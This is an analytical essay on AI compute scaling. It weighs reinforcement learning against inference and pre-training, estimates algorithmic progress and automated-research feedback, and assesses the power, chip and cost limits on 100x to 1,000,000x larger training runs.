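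The rate between inference and pre-training is the weakest part of the chain, because small errors in it grow so much. Epoch AI's version comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which predates reasoning models. As MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* summarises it, a developer can save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two more orders of magnitude of inference compute. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.)

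Ord's rate is the midpoint of that range. At the low end, matching one GPT generation would take 100x more thinking or 10,000x more RL. At the high end, it would take 10,000x more thinking or 100,000,000x more RL. So even if Ord read OpenAI's charts exactly right, his figure of a million times more RL could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction.

MIRI also compares models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models at one level of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, and models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (MIRI says 1.4). If the ratio held for a second tenfold increase, 100x more training compute would be worth about 200x more thinking and, on Ord's slopes, about 43,000x more RL. That RL figure is less than a twentieth of Ord's estimate, though it rests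 on one test at one score.

The rate is also doubtful over so wide a range. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb that each technique can save around one order of magnitude, but Ord needs the trade to hold over two orders of magnitude of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the trade works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, and gives diminishing returns outside it. For example, no amount of thinking would let GPT-2 match a current model.

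### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Even if RL scales as badly as Ord thinks, it was a bargain at first because developers were using so little of it. Suppose RL compute is a fraction s of pre-training compute, and a developer multiplies the RL by m while leaving pre-training alone. Total training compute then grows by

(1 + s × m) / (1 + s)

The table gives this multiple for four starting points. The fractions for o1 and o3 are illustrations from Ord, who had no official figures. Khatri and colleagues report the fraction for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model. For Grok 4, Ord relies on a chart without numbers from xAI's launch event, in which the two kinds of compute look about equal.

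| RL as a share of pre-training | 10x RL | 100x RL | 1,000x RL | 1,000,000x RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (o1) | 1.1x | 2x | 11x | 9,900x |
| 3.75% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 1.3x | 4.6x | 37x | 36,000x |
| 10% (o3) | 1.8x | 10x | 92x | 91,000x |
| 100% (Grok 4) | 5.5x | 50x | 500x | 500,000x |

When RL cost 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL added 9% to the total training bill. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. On Ord's rates, that increase is worth only as much as 2.2x more pre-training. The rising cost would slow progress even if each tenfold increase in RL kept producing the same gain.

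It is uncertain when RL became large enough for further increases to add much to total training compute. Greenblatt guessed in May 2025 that the RL for o3 had already taken about as much chip time as the pre-training of GPT-4, roughly ten times the amount in Ord's illustration. But he thought companies had bought enough chips since GPT-4 to do around 30 times more RL. He thought the immediate limit was a shortage of useful tasks for models to practise on.

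### Straight lines and ceilings

Ord assumes that each tenfold increase in RL keeps having about the same effect. Khatri and colleagues tested how RL scales in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In their main experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, holding back 1,000 of them for testing. They fitted the pass rate R to compute C with

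R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, this formula accurately predicted the results up to 100,000.

For their best recipe, B was about 2 in a set of shorter runs. At that value, a model achieves 90% of its possible gain when compute reaches three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times. Another 100x increase in compute would add less than 1% of the possible gain. That is a much smaller return than on Ord's slopes, where 100x more RL compute raises a score from 50% to 80%.

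But changes to the training setup can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, though it slowed early progress. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The runs also repeated the same problems many times, so they flattened partly because they lacked new ones.

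In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of answers for a model to write to each problem during RL rises with the compute budget and then levels off. In one test, 2,048 answers per problem were no better than 512. They argue that this is expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed, just as pre-training a larger model on the same text eventually stops helping.

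Developers who are free to change everything at once report steadier gains. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its RL system for log-linear improvement over many thousands of training steps. Meta reports log-linear growth in how often its Muse Spark model solves a problem on a single attempt and in how often it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. Meta measured this on the training problems, where improvement is easiest, and both companies are describing their own products.

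An S-curve and a straight line are hard to tell apart early enough for the difference to be useful. Take an invented model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and is now halfway between them, at 50%, with B = 1. After compute doubles, the S-curve gives 60.0%, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with the same slope at 50%, gives 60.4%. After compute grows 100x, the S-curve gives 79% and the straight line gives an impossible 119%.

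*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in real models. The researchers fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and coding levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for maths.

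All of these tests covered much smaller increases than the ones in question. Khatri and colleagues' furthest successful prediction, for the larger model, covered an increase of a little under 3x. Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, while Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training used 246 million. The public evidence is much thinner for RL than for pre-training, where OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss covered an increase of at least 10,000x.

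Greenblatt expected useful measures, such as performance on software engineering tasks, to improve fairly smoothly with the logarithm of RL compute for at least another two or three orders of magnitude. This is consistent with Ord's curves, which are log-linear over a similar range. However, if o3's RL matched GPT-4's pre-training and half of Grok 4's compute went into RL, then two to three orders of magnitude beyond o3 is only 8x to 80x beyond Grok 4. So his forecast is encouraging about most of the next 100x, but it doesn't extend to 1,000,000x.

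### Reinforcement learning on a better base model

Pre-training and RL each seem to make the other more useful, though Ord's comparison treats them as alternatives. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where it was practical to vary both. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained a selection of them with RL on chess puzzles.

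On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to a model's score, and that amount was larger for models that had seen more games in pre-training. The loss after pre-training also predicted the score after RL, and the prediction was better for models that had more RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on maths problems. The gain from 10x more RL may therefore depend on the pre-trained model.

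Shen and colleagues then used their fitted formula to calculate the best share of a compute budget to spend on RL. That share rose from about 20% to 28% as the budget grew. Their models used millions of times less compute than Grok 4, so the exact shares may not hold at that scale.

Ord's pessimistic rates give nearly the same split. If 100x more pre-training gives the same gain as 1,000,000x more RL, then a 1% increase in pre-training helps three times as much as a 1% increase in RL. Assuming the gains add up, a developer should then put three quarters of its training compute into pre-training and one quarter into RL, even though RL scales very poorly at these rates.

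Ord's conclusion depends heavily on pre-training having stalled. Suppose a developer that splits its training compute equally between pre-training and RL gets 100x more compute. If it can scale both by 100x, Ord's rates imply about the same gain as scaling pre-training alone by 460x. If it can't usefully scale pre-training, it can put all the added compute into RL, scaling it by 199x, but the gain is only about the same as scaling pre-training by 6x.

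Ord thought pre-training had stalled, because developers were running short of good text and GPT-4.5, which used far more compute than GPT-4, was a disappointment. Greenblatt agreed that the returns looked poor, but suspected that the model's size had kept OpenAI from doing RL on it very effectively. OpenAI's published losses have fallen faster since February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a stall, though compute may not be the cause.

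### Whether the base model sets a limit

If RL only makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already find, the gains from RL must have a limit. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay by Vladimir Nesov, makes this case using experiments in which models had many attempts at each problem. RL-trained models did better than base models with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. More RL training didn't increase the number of attempts the base models needed to catch up. Nesov worried that RL might, at most, teach a model to do in one attempt what its base model can do in a few hundred.

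Newer results suggest there is no such general limit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did find the pattern Nesov describes on several maths tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task, RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a strategy missing from 16 answers might well appear in 1,000.

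In chess, Shen and colleagues could directly observe the probability a model gave each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. RL can therefore make rare successes common, which is as useful to a user as a new ability. But the model has to produce a success before RL can reward it, and a better base model makes that more likely.

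### What repeated attempts add

A model can also use thinking time to make many separate attempts at a problem instead of following one long chain of reasoning. In the BoxNet results, the gains from extra attempts level off. The base model solved only 34% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each. If it had a 3.8% chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved 98% of them. But it has a reasonable chance on some problems and almost none on the rest, so once it has solved the easier ones, extra attempts mostly fail on the same hard problems.

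Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer among the 1,024. A program can often do this for a formal proof or for software with good tests. A business plan or a diagnosis may have no such check, and then the 34% can't be reached.

Longer reasoning lets later steps build on earlier ones. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord compares extra training to better intuition and extra inference to more methodical thought. He notes that 100x more inference commonly raises accuracy from 20% to 80% on tests that need a lot of reasoning, but that some combinations of model and test level off below 80%.

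### Paying for thought on every use

A developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking on every question. If an answer costs 10 cents, one with 100x more thinking costs $10, and one with 1,000,000x more costs $100,000. A company that gave every question 100x more thinking on the same chips could answer only a hundredth as many.

For a popular model, this can mean that RL takes less compute than longer thinking, even on Ord's slopes. Suppose serving the model over its lifetime takes ten times as much compute as training it. (Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply roughly this ratio, if final training runs were still a tenth of R&D compute in 2025.) Suppose also that half of the training compute was RL. On Ord's slopes, k times as much thinking gives the same improvement as k² times as much RL. The table gives the extra compute for each, in multiples of the original training run.

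| Same improvement from | Extra compute for thinking | Extra compute for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x thinking or 10x RL | 22 | 4.5 |
| 10x thinking or 100x RL | 90 | 50 |
| 100x thinking or 10,000x RL | 990 | 5,000 |

More RL and longer thinking use the same amount of compute when an improvement takes about 19x more thinking or 360x more RL. For smaller improvements, the developer saves compute by doing more RL, and for larger ones by letting the model think for longer. The more people use a model, the wider the range of improvements for which RL uses less compute. These comparisons assume that every question gets the extra thinking, but developers can reserve it for hard questions, which makes thinking take less compute than the table suggests.

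For a single valuable problem, scaling up thinking is far more practical than scaling up RL. A pharmaceutical company might pay $100,000 for 1,000,000x more thinking if the answer saved it a year of laboratory work. On Ord's slopes, the same improvement would take a trillion times more RL compute. But at the same price, 100x more thinking would cost $10, which is more than most chatbot questions are worth. An improvement that needs that much thinking may therefore show up in test results long before it reaches ordinary users.

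## How much of the return to compute comes through better algorithms

Most of a developer's R&D compute goes into research, not into training the models it releases. Another 100x increase in R&D compute would therefore improve models through both larger training runs and better algorithms. Forecasters disagree a good deal about how much better algorithms would contribute.

### How to measure an algorithm's contribution

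Few researchers measure algorithmic efficiency directly, by retraining old models and comparing the compute they need. Researchers more often fit a scaling law to published results and count any improvement not explained by larger models and more data as algorithmic progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. (Ho later led the work behind the ECI.) They took the Chinchilla law and let the effective numbers of parameters and tokens grow with the year of publication, Y, even when the real numbers stayed the same:

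N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by e^(a+b) each year. In the preferred fit, they doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

The method can't separate better algorithms from better training text, so it counts both as progress. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of algorithms from that of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument that correcting for this could cut the total gain by about a factor of ten. The total was 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, so the correction would lower the yearly rate from about 3x to 2.4x. Ho and colleagues point out that nothing in their data directly shows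 a total gain that large.

### Estimates from 2x to 60x a year

Other methods give similar rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an estimate of 3x a year from open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

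Estimates for the whole stack, including RL and other post-training, are further apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.5x a year from Whitfill and colleagues and 10x from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a rule of thumb close to the higher figure. It multiplies the 3x a year from pre-training by Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x from post-training to get 9x.

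MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range, 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. It is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, so it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can learn from the models they are trying to match, so the methods used at the frontier may be improving much more slowly.

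Part of the disagreement comes from missing data. Developers have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024, and researchers measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain. If a model used a third of its estimated compute, its algorithms are three times as efficient as estimated.

### How the estimate changes the credit for compute

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and training compute has grown about 5x a year. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, each tenfold increase in compute adds 14 / log₁₀(5g) points. The table shows how many points additional compute would add if algorithms stayed the same.

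| Assumed algorithmic progress | Compute's share of the yearly gain | Points per tenfold | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| 3x a year | 59% | 12 | 24 | 36 | 71 |
| 3.5x a year | 56% | 11 | 23 | 34 | 68 |
| 10x a year | 41% | 8 | 16 | 25 | 49 |
| 60x a year | 28% | 6 | 11 | 17 | 34 |

Someone who ignores algorithmic progress would expect more from the next 100x of compute than someone who assumes algorithms improve 10x a year would expect from the next 1,000x.

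As an independent check, the slope within the Llama generations, about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, implies that algorithms have improved by about 7x a year. The estimate is rough because the slopes for the three generations imply anything from about 4x to nearly 30x. It would also be too low if frontier training compute has grown by less than 5x a year since 2024.

If both trends continue, the split doesn't affect the forecast. Compute takes just under three years to grow 100x, and the index rises by 40 points in that time on every row of the table. The split matters when one trend changes. For example, if compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by about 6 points a year on the 3x estimate and 8 on the 10x estimate. But algorithms might not keep improving that fast without growth in compute.

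### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses experiments to look for the source of the 22,000x gain. The researchers trained small models with individual innovations removed, such as newer optimisers and ways of encoding word order. Most of these innovations improved efficiency by less than 2x. The separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the innovations tested together gave only 7.9x.

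Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes. Reducible loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as the 1.39 power of the transformer's (0.093/0.067), so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4x with every tenfold increase in its compute (10^0.39).

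At 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated gain from all the innovations together is 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. The transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, which also helps more at larger scale, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. If budgets had stayed at 1e16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might have been only 20x, less than the 32x from cheaper hardware under Moore's law. These estimates are the basis for the rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 2.5x a year at the frontier and 1.5x a year at small scale.

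Much of the gain needed both more compute and better algorithms, so the split between them is partly arbitrary. The transformer would have been a modest improvement if compute budgets had stayed small, and larger budgets would have achieved much less with LSTMs. By these estimates, algorithms contributed a gain of 3,360x, of which 20x didn't depend on larger budgets. On a logarithmic scale, 20x is a little over a third of 3,360x, so almost two thirds of the algorithmic gain did depend on them.

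The measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers use only part of the network for each token. In a series of ever-larger models of this kind, efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about 2x that of an ordinary transformer.

Adding a scale bonus to the next 100x of compute would count the same gain twice. Developers already use transformers, so the scaling laws and the Llama slope include the transformer's advantage, which grows with scale. A further 100x would bring an extra gain only if researchers found new algorithms that work better at the larger scale.

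The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments were small, with the largest transformer having 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the estimated total gain from 3,360x to 485x or 35,860x.

### What a tenfold increase in effective compute could provide

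Ryan Greenblatt converts effective compute into something closer to labour in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. His conversion applies to AI systems that already match top human professionals. Better algorithms can make such systems cheaper to run, faster or more capable, and he picks one combination that he thinks is achievable. Each tenfold increase in effective compute provides all of the following at once:

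- 3x more copies of the system
- 1.25x higher speed
- a 20x better rank among human professionals, where going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a 10x improvement

As an alternative to the last item, he suggests a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability within a profession, which he thinks works better beyond the human range. The table applies his rates to the three multiples.

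| Gain | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 9x | 27x | 730x |
| Speed | 1.6x | 2x | 3.8x |
| Rank among professionals | 400x | 8,000x | 64 million x |
| Or standard deviations of ability | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

Greenblatt applies the last column to the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research, when his median guess is that software alone would raise effective compute a millionfold. He starts with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. After the millionfold gain, he estimates there would be 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers, each about 6 standard deviations better than the best human.

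The evidence for these rates is thin, and Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than most of his work. He bases the figure for ability largely on exams and contests with known human scores. GPT-4 scored around one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10x to 30x the effective compute, and each new OpenAI reasoning model was about one standard deviation better than the last. But GPT-4 cost more to run than GPT-3.5, so this comparison doesn't show that ability, number of copies and speed all increase together. He also warns that being far better than the best human may add little in some fields.

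The conversion describes software progress and can't simply be applied to a larger training run. Training a model with 100x more physical compute may improve its quality, but a larger model usually takes more compute to run, so the developer may have to run fewer copies unless it buys more chips.

### When better models speed up research

If better models help researchers find better algorithms, each increase in capability makes the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. In their model, this happens when

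(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each of these terms is an elasticity. The first is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have been about 3x a year, so the ratio is 1. They use the ECI slope of 6.5 for the third term, so the condition holds if the second exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

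They know of almost no direct evidence on the size of that effect, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about 4x as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per ECI point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a total gain of roughly 10x.

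Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2% to 4% a point. Research also speeds up less than its engineers do, because labour is only one of its inputs. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged code that took very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

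The threshold is also uncertain, because the slope of 6.5, or 15 points per tenfold, includes some gains from better algorithms. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the slope is 12 points per tenfold, as in the earlier table, the threshold rises to 19%. With 10x a year and 8 points, it falls to 13%, because faster algorithmic progress implies that research effort has been more productive. The 9% figure is below both thresholds, but much closer to the second.

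### How far feedback could amplify another 100x

Feedback that is too weak to sustain an acceleration can still amplify an increase in compute. Suppose that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9 ECI points, as in the Llama comparison, and that each point makes research 9% more productive. Research effort rises by about 2.2x. With a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 2.2x too, which is about a third of an order of magnitude. That gain improves the models again, which adds about another ninth of an order of magnitude, and so on.

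The total converges to about 1.5 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of training compute that the developer initially added. After enough time, 100x more training compute would have the effect of 1,000x, 1,000x that of about 30,000x, and 1,000,000x that of a billion. If each point made research only 2% more productive, 100x would have the effect of about 150x. At the threshold, each round of feedback is as large as the last, so the total grows without limit in the model.

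This calculation extends the model of Cunningham and colleagues and assumes that its elasticities stay constant. They give several reasons why the elasticities might fall, including that AI agents may run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% speedup.

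AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose two necessary stages of training each use half of the compute, and AI systems make one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Progress then depends on the stage that AI can't improve. A shortage of good training data could limit progress in the same way. Agents might also get much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, without getting much better at the less clearly defined work that most of the economy needs.

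### Whether experiments need ever more compute

The largest uncertainty is whether AI researchers, however capable, would have enough compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. That share doesn't seem unusual, as Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models. They also point out that a cost-minimising firm spends on each input in proportion to what it expects that input to contribute. By that reasoning, OpenAI expected much more from experiments and other research than from making its final runs larger. However, the 90% also includes synthetic data and unreleased models, so it doesn't measure the value of experiments alone.

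How much another 100x in compute would help research depends on how large experiments have to be. Suppose a developer spends 90% of its R&D compute on experiments and 10% on its final run, and each useful experiment takes 1% as much compute as the final run. The developer can then do 900 experiments. If its whole budget grows 100x and useful experiments must grow along with the final run, it can still do only 900. If experiments of today's size remain useful, it can do 90,000.

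Finding better algorithms probably requires increasingly large experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research suggesting that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer fits this pattern. It needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so a researcher who tested it only on tiny models would have underrated it. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones. If AI systems produced many more ideas without more compute to test them, many of the best ideas could go unnoticed.

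But many improvements work about equally well at every scale, so small experiments can find them. Small experiments can also reveal that a method will help more at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* detected the transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight old chips, although it couldn't estimate the eventual gain precisely. Better researchers, human or artificial, could also get more information from each experiment. Compute per researcher has grown enormously over the past decade, yet developers still compete for both chips and researchers. This suggests that research doesn't need the two in fixed proportions, but the evidence is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments near frontier scale, which has probably grown much less than total compute.

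Whitfill and Wu (2025) directly estimated how far labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that scale-dependence can support plausible arguments both for and against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms bring no further gain until training compute catches up. In that case, automated research with a fixed stock of chips would soon stall. But researchers may have found mainly algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. With a fixed budget, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training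 runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

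## How many more orders of magnitude can be paid for, powered and built

Steep returns to another 1,000x of compute matter only if someone can supply it. The baseline is still Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP.

### Years, dollars and gigawatts

The table below converts the multiples into dates, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025. The first row continues the trend in training compute since 2020. The third uses Epoch AI's (2026) figure for how fast the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing. The last row assumes that budgets stop growing and only compute per dollar improves.

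| Growth in training compute | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | mid-2028 | late 2029 | early 2034 |
| 4x a year | late 2028 | mid-2030 | mid-2035 |
| 2.5x a year | mid-2030 | early 2033 | mid-2040 |
| 1.4x a year | early 2039 | 2046 | 2066 |

Publicly known runs have already fallen behind the first row's growth rate of 5x a year. At that rate, a run of 2.5e27 FLOP would have followed Grok 4 within a year, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year later.

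To estimate cost and power, we can use Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, where Anthropic runs its models. By Epoch AI's estimate, it has the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts (GW) and a capital cost of $35 billion. That is $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would keep about 100,000 H100s busy for 100 days, so a site built for that run would cost about $5 billion and draw 0.16 GW. (The $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is much lower because it works out at $2 per chip-hour, which is more like a rental price.)

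| | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the site, 2025 technology, 100-day run | $510 billion | $5.1 trillion | $5,100 trillion |
| Power, 2025 technology, 100-day run | 16 GW | 160 GW | 160,000 GW |
| Cost of the site, better chips, 300-day run | $62 billion | $320 billion | $59 trillion |
| Power, better chips, 300-day run | 2.6 GW | 16 GW | 4,500 GW |

The last two rows assume the runs take place 3, 5 and 10 years after Grok 4. They also assume that compute per dollar improves 1.4x a year, as in *Slowdown After 2028*, and energy efficiency 1.28x a year, as in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*. On these assumptions, a site for the 100x run would cost less than twice as much as New Carlisle, and one for the 1,000x run about nine times as much. The millionfold run would draw more than nine times the 477 GW that US power stations produced on average in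 2023.

Toby Ord illustrates what a millionfold increase in compute would take, without allowing for better chips. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. To get 1,000,000x the compute, it would have to replace each GPU with five data centres of the same size and run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity. Ord was showing why reinforcement learning alone can't deliver another GPT-sized improvement. His electricity figure may be too low, since 246 million chip-hours at 1.6 kilowatts per chip, multiplied by a million, is over 90 years of US electricity production at the 2023 rate, or roughly 12 years of the world's.

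### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. The last column below gives its ranges as multiples of Grok 4's training compute.

| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 | 20x to 600x |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 | 40x to 4,000x |
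| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 200x to 10,000x |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 120x to 400,000x |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 | 6,000x to 200,000x |

Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the training compute of Grok 4, and about as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. Power would be the first limit, followed by the supply of chips.

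The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP to train on a cluster that needed 27 MW. A 2e29 FLOP run is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3x as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

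Latency sets a minimum length for a training run. Training processes one batch of text at a time, because each batch changes the model. Within a batch, each layer of the model waits for the layer before it, and larger models have more layers. Developers can put more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size this helps little. With 2024 networking hardware, a run much above 1e32 FLOP would take too long however many chips it used.

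None of these ranges reaches 1,000,000x. A run that large would need more power, chips and data than Epoch AI's highest estimates for 2030, and a different way of connecting the chips.

### The forecast against the facts of 2026

To reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute must grow 3x a year from Grok 4. If nobody has trained a larger model since Grok 4, it must grow about 4.1x a year from October 2026.

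Data centres have grown at about the pace this requires. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Allowing for errors in the estimates, the rate could be from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. By November 2026, the largest site had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At the speed per chip that xAI achieved with Grok 4, a site of that size could do 15 times as much computation in 100 days as Grok 4's training used.

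In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several bigger ones are due. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. If Meta used the whole site to train one model for 300 days, the run could use 5.4e28 FLOP, slightly more than 100 times Grok 4's training compute. So a site already under construction could provide the next 100x by late 2028 if it opens on time and Meta is willing to commit it to one model for most of a year.

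Chip supply is also growing within the forecast range. The 2024 forecast assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year, so supply measured in computing power would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. It has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. A 2e29 FLOP training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

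Power supply has not stopped construction so far. New Carlisle passed 1 GW, the low end of the forecast for a single campus in 2030, four years early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and builders can complete a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. The grid expands more slowly. The 2024 study found that new US power plants waited about five years for a grid connection and transmission lines typically took ten years to build. All the world's AI chips drew a little over 10 GW at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A single 1,000x run would need more power than that, even with the better chips of 2030.

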